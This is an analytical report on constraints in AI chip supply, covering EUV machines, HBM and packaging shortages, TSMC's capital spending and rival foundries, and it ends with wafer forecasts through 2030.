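An EUV machine depends on parts that few companies can make. The light source fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so mirrors have to focus it. The German company Zeiss makes the most important ones by depositing many extremely thin layers on a precisely curved surface. A small error in a layer or the curve can make a mirror unusable.

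Patel estimates that each machine uses about 18 of these optical parts, so ASML needs about 1,200 for 65 machines and 2,000 for 110. At such low volumes, the work is closer to a craft than mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, and a new employee can't learn the job quickly.

The stages that carry the mask and the wafer are also difficult to make. They move in opposite directions during each exposure. Successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometers, so each moving part has to be even more accurate. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and rebuilds and tests it there, a process that takes many months.

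Part of the delay comes from caution. Patel says ASML and its suppliers had not tried to expand on a large scale because they didn't expect demand to grow so much. His March estimate therefore partly reflected their plans at the time. The increases planned for 2027 and 2028 need no new cleanrooms at ASML, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the July call. Any further increase would depend on ASML's suppliers. ASML began building a second large campus in September 2026, but the campus is unlikely to add many machines before the end of the decade.

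Higher prices alone would not quickly increase the supply of lithography machines, because training more people and finishing more mirrors would take years. AI companies could easily pay more, since the machines for one gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt itself.

Chipmakers could avoid EUV by making AI chips on older 7 nm processes with DUV machines. Patel thinks this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but probably not on a large scale. Each 7 nm chip does less work than a newer one, so a model has to run on more of them, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one.

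### More wafers from each machine

Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in machine speed. ASML rates its newest model at 260 wafers an hour, more than three times the 75 he uses, and expects a more powerful light source to allow about 330 by 2031. Real production is slower, probably because fine patterns need more light than the rating assumes and because many machines in use are older.

If machines delivered from 2026 on averaged 100 wafers an hour and the older ones stayed at 75, the 2030 ceiling would rise from 200 to about 240 gigawatts. Upgrading the older machines could raise it further, and many upgrades are software that takes little machine time to install. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026 was €300 million higher than it expected, because chipmakers wanted more output from machines they already had.

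New nodes could cancel out this gain. ASML says the latest memory nodes need more lithography, and N2 may also need more EUV passes than N3. If each gigawatt required 2.4 million passes instead of 2 million, the ceiling would fall back to 200 gigawatts.

The number of wafers per gigawatt adds even more uncertainty. The lower estimate, around 25,000 N3 wafers, would reduce the requirement to about 1.4 million passes per gigawatt and raise Patel's original ceiling to roughly 285 gigawatts. Forecasters can use 200 gigawatts as a central value but not as a physical limit.

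### Whether TSMC can get the machines

TSMC said in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In October, it described equipment supply as tight but again pointed to this early planning.

These statements can be consistent with ASML's October warning. TSMC may have secured machines for its announced fabs while memory makers, or TSMC's later projects, have to wait. Larger orders could also explain the change in tone. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026) reports that TSMC's estimates of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within two quarters. This is weak evidence because the article is a short AI-drafted summary that gets Wei's job title wrong.

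Forecasts of output from TSMC's announced fabs therefore don't need a large reduction for missing lithography machines. Fabs that TSMC has not yet announced are at greater risk of a machine shortage, because its competitors and the memory makers are ordering from the same supplier.

### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory and logic

CoWoS packaging was the first major shortage. Chiam and colleagues count it among the constraints that followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. TSMC could package only about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its capacity rose to 35,000 to 40,000 by the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025.

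This was nearly a fivefold increase in two years, much faster than the growth in logic wafers. Packaging is simpler than making the dies, so TSMC can add packaging capacity sooner.

| Period | Scarcest part | AI's share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | CoWoS | Nearly all |
| Second half of 2025 | HBM | Nearly all |
| 2026 | N3 wafers as well as HBM | Just under 60% of N3 |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. These companies' share of CoWoS fell to between 80% and 85% as TSMC expanded packaging in 2025. In Epoch AI's separate analysis of the whole of 2025, the share was more than 90% for both CoWoS and HBM, but only about 12% for advanced logic. The N3 share comes from Chiam and colleagues and also includes host CPUs and network chips.

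A high share alone doesn't prove a shortage. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, and Epoch AI measures HBM supply by market value, so AI's share would be high even if memory makers had idle lines. US export controls also removed most Chinese demand, which raised the four companies' share.

The actions of suppliers and customers are better evidence of a memory shortage. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for EUV machines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

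Logic became scarce later because AI companies could at first outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM is made from DRAM but takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with Rubin's HBM4 and to rise further with the next version.

One reason is that each HBM die needs vertical connections through the silicon to carry data between dies in a stack. These connections and the circuits for a very wide data path take space that could otherwise hold memory cells.

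Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack of good dies. If each layer joins correctly 98% of the time, 85% of 8-layer stacks work, but only 78% of 12-layer stacks do. Chiam and colleagues note that Amazon's Trainium3 and a new version of Google's TPU are moving from 8 to 12 layers.

High speed lowers the yield further. Nvidia wants HBM4 to transfer about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and memory makers have had trouble reaching this speed at acceptable yields. These effects could multiply to give the observed ratio. As an illustration, if an HBM die took twice the area per bit of ordinary DRAM, 85% as many dies passed the tests, and 78% of stacks worked, HBM would need 2 ÷ (0.85 × 0.78), or about three times as many wafers for the same number of bits.

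Ordinary DRAM can't easily replace HBM because it is too slow. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes per second along 11 to 13 mm of a chip's edge. Ordinary DRAM along the same length would move 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less, and much of the processor would sit idle waiting for data. Slower memory could suit agents that work for hours without supervision, but Patel argues that customers with valuable tasks don't want to wait a day for a result they could have in hours.

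Weak phone and PC sales free wafers for AI memory, but HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as the memory in those devices. In the model by Chiam and colleagues, a 25% drop in consumer device sales would free bits equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, yet the freed wafers could increase HBM production by only 20 to 27%. Their main forecast is a drop of 10 to 15%, which would allow an increase of 8 to 16%.

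Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM prices rose so much that its profit margins approached or exceeded those on existing HBM contracts. Customers will probably have to pay more for HBM in 2027. New memory fabs won't help much before late 2027 or 2028, because memory makers lost money in 2023 and put off building them.

### Is packaging still a limit?

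Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that CoWoS was tight but easing, and that logic wafers had become the main limit. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and described a large gap between demand and capacity.

The two accounts are four months apart, and demand rose in between. They are also consistent if TSMC planned its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expected to make. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC takes N3 limits into account when it plans CoWoS, since packaging lines would be useless without logic dies. When TSMC then gets more N3 wafers than expected from its existing fabs, it no longer has enough packaging capacity.

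A rough calculation also points to a shortage of CoWoS wafers. AI accelerators use about a million logic wafers in 2026. At the earlier ratio of 1.3 CoWoS wafers for each logic wafer, they need about 1.3 million CoWoS wafers, 13% more than the 1.154 million that Morgan Stanley forecast for the year. Low N3 yields would reduce the need, because there would be fewer working dies to package.

Larger packages will make the problem worse. 张 reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5 times the reticle limit and is developing packages 9 and 14 times the limit. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer could hold at most 16 packages at 5 times the limit, 9 at 9 times and 5 at 14 times. The real numbers are lower because large rectangles leave much of a round wafer unused.

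Packaging is a less strict limit than N3 wafers because TSMC's customers can get it elsewhere. ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s intended for China. Intel offers EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Amazon and Google have adopted it to different degrees for Trainium and TPUs. Wei welcomed a newer version, EMIB-T, because the dies Intel packages can still come from TSMC wafers.

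A shortage of test machines could also delay finished chips. Wei said that these machines were in short supply and that some newer products need more testing.

### What will limit AI chips in 2027 and 2028

Comparing the supplies of silicon and HBM in 2026 helps show whether there will be enough HBM in 2027. If AI uses 1.09 million N3 wafers, at 160 wafers per thousand Rubins, and 400,000 N5 wafers, at 65 per thousand Blackwells, TSMC makes enough silicon for about 13 million chips. At 288 gigabytes of HBM each, those chips need 30 billion gigabits. The model by Chiam and colleagues implies HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits, so supplies of silicon and HBM are roughly in balance.

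The balance depends on how many wafers each chip takes. At the low estimate of 70 N3 wafers per thousand Rubins, TSMC could make nearly 22 million chips. These would need 50 billion gigabits of HBM, far more than the model includes. This favors the higher wafer estimate, although both that estimate and the HBM figure come from SemiAnalysis.

Existing fabs could provide 0.46 to 1.02 million more N3 wafers for AI in 2027, which would raise the number of chips by 22 to 49%. HBM production would have to rise by about the same percentage. HBM takes 22 to 28% of the world's DRAM wafers, so the increase would require another 5 to 6% of those wafers in the low case and 11 to 14% in the high case. The expected drop in phone and PC sales would free only about 3%. Memory makers would have to get the rest by expanding existing fabs, improving yields or making less memory for ordinary servers.

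The low case seems achievable, and N3 wafers would then be the tighter limit. In the high case, HBM would probably run out first. Packaging could still hold back particular customers in 2027, especially those with very large chips, but TSMC and its competitors can expand it faster than wafer or memory supply can grow.

EUV machines will limit supply more in 2028, as chipmakers finish new logic and memory fabs. Patel expects them to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. If AI demand reaches 2 to 3 million wafers in 2028, that will be 0.6 to 1.6 million more than in 2026, enough for another 10 to 26 gigawatts of Rubins. Meeting this extra demand would take 34 to 92 machines, including those for memory, out of the roughly 150 that ASML plans to deliver in 2026 and 2027.

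Producing 2 million AI wafers in 2028, the lower end of the range, would leave most of ASML's new machines for other buyers. Producing 3 million, the upper end, would take about 60% of them, and many of the machines delivered late in 2027 would not be running at full speed until well into 2028.

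## Judging how much TSMC and its rivals will build

The number of leading-edge wafers AI companies can buy before 2030 depends mostly on how much TSMC spends between 2025 and 2027. By the rough estimates below, TSMC's rivals could supply AI companies with 11,000 to 60,000 wafers per month in 2029. TSMC should be able to make about 500,000 per month for all its customers by the end of 2026.

### What TSMC has spent

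TSMC's capital expenditure (capex) fell in 2023 and 2024 and passed its 2022 peak only in 2025. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from TSMC's annual results, and the company gave those for 2024 and 2025 in January 2026. The 2026 revenue figure is based on its forecast of 44% growth.

| Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | $56.8 billion | 53% |
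| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | $176 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC first planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. In April it expected to reach the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC left the budget unchanged in October, although it raised its sales forecast the same day. TSMC spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters combined, so its spending in the first and fourth quarters must total at least $30.5 billion to reach the low end of the budget.

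For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts TSMC capex of $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 张. These forecasts are 21 to 45% above the middle of the 2026 budget. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, saying only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years.

### From capex to wafers

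A chipmaker pays for land, buildings and machines long before it sells a wafer from them. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost no wafers in 2026 and few in 2027, and that TSMC was spending for 2028 and 2029. Spending on machines for a finished cleanroom adds wafers sooner, because installation takes only 9 to 12 months. Most of the 2027 budget will affect supply in 2029 and 2030.

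TSMC doesn't publish what capacity costs, but its total capex allows a rough estimate. It plans to spend 70 to 80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes. If 75% of its capex from 2023 to 2025 also went to advanced processes, that was $76 billion. Assuming capacity comes online a year after the spending, this money paid for what TSMC added between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026.

If the combined capacity of N3 and N5 rises by 25% a year, it grows from about 205,000 to 400,000 wafers per month over those three years. N2 adds almost 100,000, which brings the total increase to about 295,000, so each 1,000 wafers per month of capacity costs around $260 million. This estimate is probably too low, because some of the machines installed in 2026 came out of that year's budget.

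TSMC says the same capacity is "substantially" more expensive for N2 than for N3, and more expensive again for A14. When an analyst asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei named higher demand and then rising machine prices, so part of the increase buys no extra capacity.

If N2 and A14 capacity costs 50% more, or $390 million per 1,000 wafers per month, the 2026 budget pays for about 120,000 wafers per month of new capacity, compared with 180,000 at the old cost. A 2027 budget of $75 billion to $90 billion would pay for about 145,000 to 175,000 at the higher cost.

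TSMC's own capacity targets have also gone up. An analyst on the July call cited a chart from a TSMC event that showed N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the number was now bigger.

### The case that TSMC built too little

*TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, blames the shortage on TSMC's spending in 2023 and 2024. TSMC's spending fell after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while cloud companies sharply increased theirs. Because a fab takes years to build, the effect reached customers in 2025 and 2026.

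The article accepts that TSMC acted rationally, because nearly all of a foundry's costs are capex, which doesn't fall when customers stop ordering. But caution doesn't remove the risk of guessing wrong about demand. If TSMC builds too much, it pays for idle fabs, and if it builds too little, cloud companies lose revenue they could have earned with more chips. Stratechery therefore argues that asking TSMC for more wafers won't work, and that only the fear of losing orders to a competitor would make it invest more.

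If TSMC had kept capex at its 2022 level in 2023 and 2024, it would have spent $12.4 billion more than it did. If 75% of that had gone to advanced processes, it would have paid for capacity of about 36,000 wafers per month, or 430,000 a year, at the $260 million per 1,000 wafers per month estimated above. That is about 40% of the roughly 1.09 million N3 wafers AI uses in 2026.

It is much less clear that TSMC should have known this in 2023. AI accelerators used only about 45,000 leading-edge wafers that year, and TSMC's revenue fell by 9%. Until 2025, AI companies were short of packaging, not logic wafers. The criticism is stronger for the period after 2024, when AI orders were growing fast. Even after the July increase, TSMC is investing a much smaller share of its revenue than it did in 2021 and 2022.

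### TSMC's reasons for caution

Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the 2026 budget and that careless spending would be "a big disaster to TSMC". By July, he was explaining why TSMC can't simply add up its customers' requests. He believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth".

If three cloud companies each plan to win 40% of the same market, each plan may be reasonable, but together they add up to 120%. If TSMC built enough to supply all three, it would build 20% too much even if no customer exaggerated. TSMC therefore also estimates total demand itself and compares that estimate with its customers' combined plans.

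The cost of an idle fab depends on its price per wafer and its construction cost. The next table compares two fabs that can each make 30,000 wafers per month. The Taiwanese fab has the N2 capacity cost estimated above and the N2 wafer price assumed earlier. The American fab costs more to build and sells its wafers for less, as a rival's fab might if it had to attract customers away from TSMC. At each fab, the machines lose their value over 5 years and the building over 20, and other fixed costs are $1 billion a year.

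| | TSMC fab in Taiwan | Rival's fab in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of machines | $9 billion | $14 billion |
| Cost of building | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Fixed costs per year | $2.95 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Materials and other costs per wafer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Price per wafer | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly profit at full use | $6.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly profit at 60% use | $2.7 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
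| Use needed to break even | 32% | 71% |

At full use, the Taiwanese fab sells 360,000 wafers a year and earns $26,000 on each before fixed costs. At 60% use, it sells 216,000, and that 40% drop in sales cuts profit by 58%. If a glut also cut the price by a quarter, profit would fall to about $1 billion.

One half-empty fab would therefore hurt TSMC but not ruin it, at least at current prices. A slump that hit many new fabs at once would be much worse, because TSMC aims for a return on equity in the high 20s. A rival with the costs in the right-hand column would take a serious risk by building without firm orders.

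N2 gives some evidence of how margins behave when fabs aren't full. TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, when N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue. To have this effect at that share of revenue, N2 would need a gross margin of only about 20 to 30%. Unused capacity explains only part of that low margin, because early production has other costs too.

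Stratechery is probably right that customers lose far more than TSMC does when capacity is missing. If one such fab made only Rubins, at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, its output would supply 6.5 gigawatts a year. Patel's projection for Anthropic linked 4 gigawatts to $60 billion of revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the chips lost by not building the fab would have brought in nearly $100 billion a year. The customers would also have had to spend over $300 billion on data centers, so their lost profit is much smaller than their lost revenue.

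### Prices and prepayments

TSMC has ruled out sudden large price increases, though it could respond to the shortage by charging much more. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 59.9% for 2025 as a whole.

Smaller price increases are common. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because more of the wafers were leading-edge. Huang answered that price increases in the last few years had only covered inflation, and that fuller fabs and better productivity had raised profits. He spoke before the increases of up to 15% on some N3 wafers in the second half of 2026. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that TSMC now asserts its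 bargaining power more openly.

A 15% price increase on the Taiwanese fab's wafers would add $1.6 billion to its yearly profit without any new machines. Scarcity therefore reduces the pressure on TSMC to build more capacity, though high profits also give it the money to do so.

Higher wafer prices would do little to reduce AI demand. At Epoch AI's central price estimates, the 61,000 leading-edge wafers in a gigawatt of Rubins cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the gigawatt's total cost of roughly $50 billion. Doubling the wafer price would make an AI data center only slightly more expensive, but could force makers of cheaper phones and PCs to cut orders.

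Prepayments address the risk of idle fabs more directly. A customer pays before production and gets the money back as a discount on later wafers. If the contract lets the foundry keep the money when the customer orders too little, the payment covers some of the cost of the idle capacity. TSMC took prepayments from some customers during the 2021 shortage. On its January and July 2026 calls, it described planning capacity with customers but didn't mention prepayments.

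To protect TSMC fully in the example, customers would have to pay $26,000 for each wafer they left unused, or $3.7 billion a year if the fab ran at 60% of capacity. The large cloud companies plan to spend about $600 billion in 2026, so they could afford such a guarantee for several fabs. If they announced that they had signed one, that would be a good reason to raise a supply forecast, because TSMC could then build for demand it considers uncertain.

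### Past shortages and gluts

TSMC's last large expansion also began in a shortage. In 2021, when chips were scarce during the pandemic, it announced a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion. But phone and PC sales fell in 2022, and that October TSMC cut the year's budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion, partly because machines were arriving late.

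Some of the surplus lasted for years. TSMC's Fab 15B, built for 7 nm chips, ran at about 70% of capacity until the end of 2025. A forecaster who extended the growth of 2021 would have been badly wrong about 7 nm, even though TSMC's total revenue rose 76% from 2023 to 2025.

Memory makers made the opposite mistake after the same slump by delaying new fabs, which left them short of capacity when AI demand rose. Spending cuts in a glut tend to cause the next shortage, because the fabs that companies cancel would have started production two to three years later.

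TSMC can handle a surplus better now. It can use most N5 machines for N3, and phone makers would probably buy spare N3 wafers at a lower price. However, a few cloud and AI companies now account for much of the growth in orders, so they could all cut back at the same time.

### How long it takes to switch to another foundry

Epoch AI's central assumption is that TSMC's competitors had about a tenth of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2025, or about 32,000 wafers per month. The competitors used some of that capacity for their own chips.

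Samsung and Intel can't manufacture a chip from a finished TSMC design, because each process has its own rules for the size and spacing of wires and transistors, and its own library of ready-made circuits. To switch foundries, engineers have to lay out the chip again, check its timing and power use, order new masks and make test chips.

Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years to ramp up production. In July he put the total at about five years. By his January figures, a company that chose a new foundry in December 2026 would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

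Wei benefits if customers believe switching is slow, but Stratechery, which argues that they should switch, also says getting a chip working on a new process takes years. A company can shorten the wait by designing for two foundries at once, as Tesla is doing with Samsung and TSMC, but it then pays for the design work twice. The customers that matter most for supply before 2030 are those that have already started designing for another foundry.

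A rival's wafer may also have fewer usable chips. In the earlier model for an H100-sized die, the share of usable dies falls from 72% at 0.10 defects per cm² to 38% at 0.30, so a customer would need nearly twice as many wafers for the same number of chips.

### Samsung

Samsung is the rival most likely to add a meaningful number of wafers for AI before 2030. It has a 2 nm process in production in South Korea and is preparing a fab for it in Taylor, Texas. The memory shortage has made Samsung very profitable, so it also has more money than most competitors. But its memory business also needs EUV machines and cleanrooms, and may earn a better return on them.

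Tesla is Samsung's best-documented outside customer. In July 2025, Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033, and Musk said it was for Tesla's AI6 chip, which Samsung would make in Taylor. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year. At $20,000 per wafer, that buys around 100,000 wafers a year, or 8,000 per month. Musk called the $16.5 billion a minimum and expected the actual amount to be several times higher.

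Anthropic may be another customer. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a Hungarian article about Terafab, links to an October report on Anthropic and a Samsung 2 nm chip. Even if Anthropic has placed an order, a design that began in 2026 is unlikely to reach high volume much before 2029.

Texas gave Samsung's Taylor fab a $250 million grant. *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) puts Samsung's investment in the state at about $40 billion. At the $20 billion assumed for an American fab, that could pay for capacity of at most 60,000 wafers per month, and some of the money may have gone to Samsung's older site in Austin.

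Evidence on Samsung's yields is poor. Samsung doesn't publish defect densities, and press reports usually give yield percentages without a die size. Tesla's choice of Samsung suggests it expects acceptable yields, but its chips for cars and robots may be smaller than a Rubin die, which would make good yields easier to reach. A reasonable range for Samsung in 2029 is 8,000 to 30,000 wafers per month for AI. The low end applies if Tesla orders only the minimum, and the high end if half of the capacity that the $40 billion could pay for goes to AI customers.

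### Intel

Intel makes its own PC processors in Arizona on 18A, a process that competes with TSMC's newest nodes. In October 2025, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that 18A yields were good enough to supply products but too low for normal profit margins. He expected yields to reach a level acceptable to the industry in 2027.

New buildings won't add much to Intel's capacity before 2030. In February 2025, Intel delayed the start of its first Ohio fab from the end of 2026 to 2030 or 2031. Its outside customers will therefore depend on the fabs it already has, and Intel's own processors will probably take most of that capacity.

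Microsoft said in 2024 that it would make a chip on 18A, but gave no volume. Apple could become a larger customer. If it moved a fifth of its basic Mac chips to Intel, as in the earlier example, Intel would get orders for about 3,000 wafers per month. TSMC could then sell an AI company the N3 or N2 wafers that Apple no longer needed, so a rival can relieve the shortage without making any AI chips.

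The next process, 14A, depends more on outside customers. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might stop developing 14A if it couldn't find a large outside customer. In October 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed that Terafab would license the process, according to HardverFokusz.hu. That makes cancellation less likely, but a license doesn't give Intel more fabs of its own.

Intel could supply or free up roughly 3,000 to 15,000 wafers per month for AI in 2029. The low end corresponds to the Apple order and the high end to half of a 30,000-wafer fab.

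### Terafab

Terafab is the largest and least certain of the new projects. Tesla and Musk's rocket company SpaceX plan to make, package and test logic and memory chips at one site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Published costs cover different stages. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, gives more than $16.8 billion for the first phase. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, gives $55 billion for the initial buildout and $119 billion for all phases.

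Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports a goal of 1 terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power a year, on a schedule that Musk called "very aggressive". Rubin requires 61,000 leading-edge wafers per gigawatt. At that rate, Terafab would have to make 61 million wafers a year, about 16 times the world's leading-edge output in 2025.

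The project's wafer targets would supply far less than a terawatt a year. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* says that 700,000 of the million wafers would be memory, which leaves at most 300,000 for logic. The logic wafers would be enough for about 59 gigawatts of Rubins a year, and the memory wafers for about 49. These amounts roughly match, but each is only 5 to 6% of a terawatt. Tesla's and SpaceX's chips may need less silicon per gigawatt than Rubin, but hardly by a factor of 17 or more.

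At the rates used earlier, even the smaller target would need about 195 EUV machines, roughly 130 for 300,000 logic wafers per month and 65 for 700,000 memory wafers. ASML plans to make 110 for all its customers in 2028. Terafab has reportedly started ordering from ASML and other suppliers. Musk expects faster deliveries and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

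That date is about 24 to 28 months after the Texas governor announced the project in August 2026. It is just possible by Wei's general figure of two to three years, but the average US fab took 30 months in the 2010s, and Musk's team has never run a leading-edge fab. The 14A process also has to be ready in time. A SpaceX filing cited in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) leaves specific projects, timelines and spending to later negotiations.

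TSMC's involvement could improve the odds, but the two sides disagree on who would run the fab. Musk said on October 7 that his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Wei's condition is that TSMC run any fab it uses there, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* also reports. Both conditions could be met if TSMC leased a separate building and ran it alone. HardverFokusz.hu reports that TSMC would not license its technology to Terafab, so the rest of the site would still depend on Intel's process.

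If capacity costs $20 billion per 30,000 wafers per month, the money for the first phase could pay for about 25,000 wafers per month. If production began in October 2028 and ramped up over 18 months, the fab would start an average of 12,500 wafers per month in 2029. Some of the money will probably go to memory and packaging, so 10,000 is a generous estimate for logic. If production were delayed by a year or more, the fab would add little or nothing in 2029.

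### Rapidus and SMIC

Rapidus is a Japanese company that large firms such as Toyota and Sony founded in 2022 with government support. It is developing a 2 nm process with IBM in Hokkaido. It started a pilot line in April 2025, made its first working transistors that July and planned volume production for 2027. A working transistor shows that the basic process functions, but it is almost no help in predicting the yield of a large chip.

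Rapidus's early partners include Tenstorrent, a designer of AI chips. If Rapidus starts on time and takes two years to ramp up, it will reach full output in 2029. It has no production history, so it will probably take longer, and customers may begin with small orders. A range of 0 to 5,000 wafers per month for AI in 2029 seems reasonable.

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with several DUV exposures each. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous ones, which raises costs and makes defects more likely. SMIC has made 7 nm chips for Huawei this way since at least 2023. In December 2025, TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip, but it was still clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

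A forecast should count SMIC's wafers separately. Its 7 nm wafers aren't leading-edge by the definition used here, and they go mostly to Chinese designers. They can add to China's AI computing power, but a cloud company short of Nvidia chips or TPUs can't use them as a substitute.

### What the rivals could add by 2029

The ranges in the next table are assumptions based on the calculations above, not company plans.

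| Company | Process | Named outside customers or partners | Evidence on yield | Wafers per month for AI in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2 nm | Tesla, possibly Anthropic | No published defect density | 8,000–30,000 |
| Intel | 18A, later 14A | Microsoft, possibly Apple | Normal yields expected in 2027 | 3,000–15,000 |
| Terafab | Intel 14A | Tesla and SpaceX, its owners | None before production | 0–10,000 |
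| Rapidus | 2 nm | Tenstorrent | Working test transistors | 0–5,000 |
| SMIC | 7 nm and a denser successor | Huawei | Chips on sale, yield unknown | Counted separately |
| **Total** | | | | **11,000–60,000** |

The high total requires every company to do well at the same time, which is unlikely. If the rivals' yields on large dies were half of TSMC's, 60,000 of their wafers would provide only as many working chips as 30,000 TSMC wafers.

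Rivals may add more to supply by prompting TSMC to build than through their own production. Wei said in July that TSMC considers the competition in every capacity decision, and in October that it had no intention of leaving business to others. If competition led TSMC to add 10% to a 2027 budget of $75 billion, the extra money would pay for capacity of about 14,000 leading-edge wafers per month, which is more than Terafab is likely to make in 2029 even if it opens on time.

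## Calculating a plausible range for supply through 2030

The world will probably make about 12 million leading-edge wafers in 2030, three times as many as in 2025. A plausible range is 9 to 14 million. In the central case, AI companies could get around 6 million. Whether this will be enough depends partly on how many more wafers they would have bought in 2026 if TSMC had been able to make them, and nobody has published that number.

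### How fast capacity has grown

TSMC's capacity for its most advanced processes grew by an average of more than 25% a year from 2020 to 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024). Growth differed widely between nodes, because a node's capacity usually grows very fast at first and then levels off.

| Year | N7 family | N5 family | N3 family |
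|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +14% | +100% | – |
| 2022 | – | +75% | – |
| 2023 | – | +14% | First full year |
| 2024 | – | – | More than +200% |
| 2025 | – | +41% | +79% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 are plans that TSMC announced in June 2021, as reported in *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021). The 2024 figure is TSMC's own, and those for 2025 come from Epoch AI's estimates of wafers shipped. N5 was five years old in 2025 and would normally have been growing slowly, but Blackwell chips and fuller production lines led to a second period of rapid growth.

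The time a node takes to reach 100,000 wafers per month also varies.

| Node | Start of volume production | About 100,000 wafers per month | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | End of 2019 | 20 months |
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | First half of 2021 | 1 year |
| N3 | End of 2022 | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | End of 2026 or early 2027 (planned) | 1 to 1.5 years |

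TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) gives the N7 start date. *TSMC 7nm EUV has entered mass production* (De Maesschalck, 2019) reports a forecast of one million 7 nm wafers for 2019, an average of 83,000 per month, so the monthly rate probably reached 100,000 around the end of that year.

N5 had the fastest ramp-up, going by reported capacity. DIGITIMES put its capacity at 90,000 wafers per month in late 2020 and 105,000 in the first half of 2021. But TSMC had shipped only about 500,000 N5 wafers by June 2021, fewer than that capacity could have produced. It had lost Huawei's chip division as a customer in September 2020.

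N3 production ramped up more slowly than expected. In late 2023, TrendForce forecast 100,000 wafers per month by the second half of 2024. In September 2024, SemiMedia's *TSMC ramps up 3nm production amid soaring demand* (2024) forecast only 80,000 at the end of the year.

### How accurate SEMI's forecasts have been

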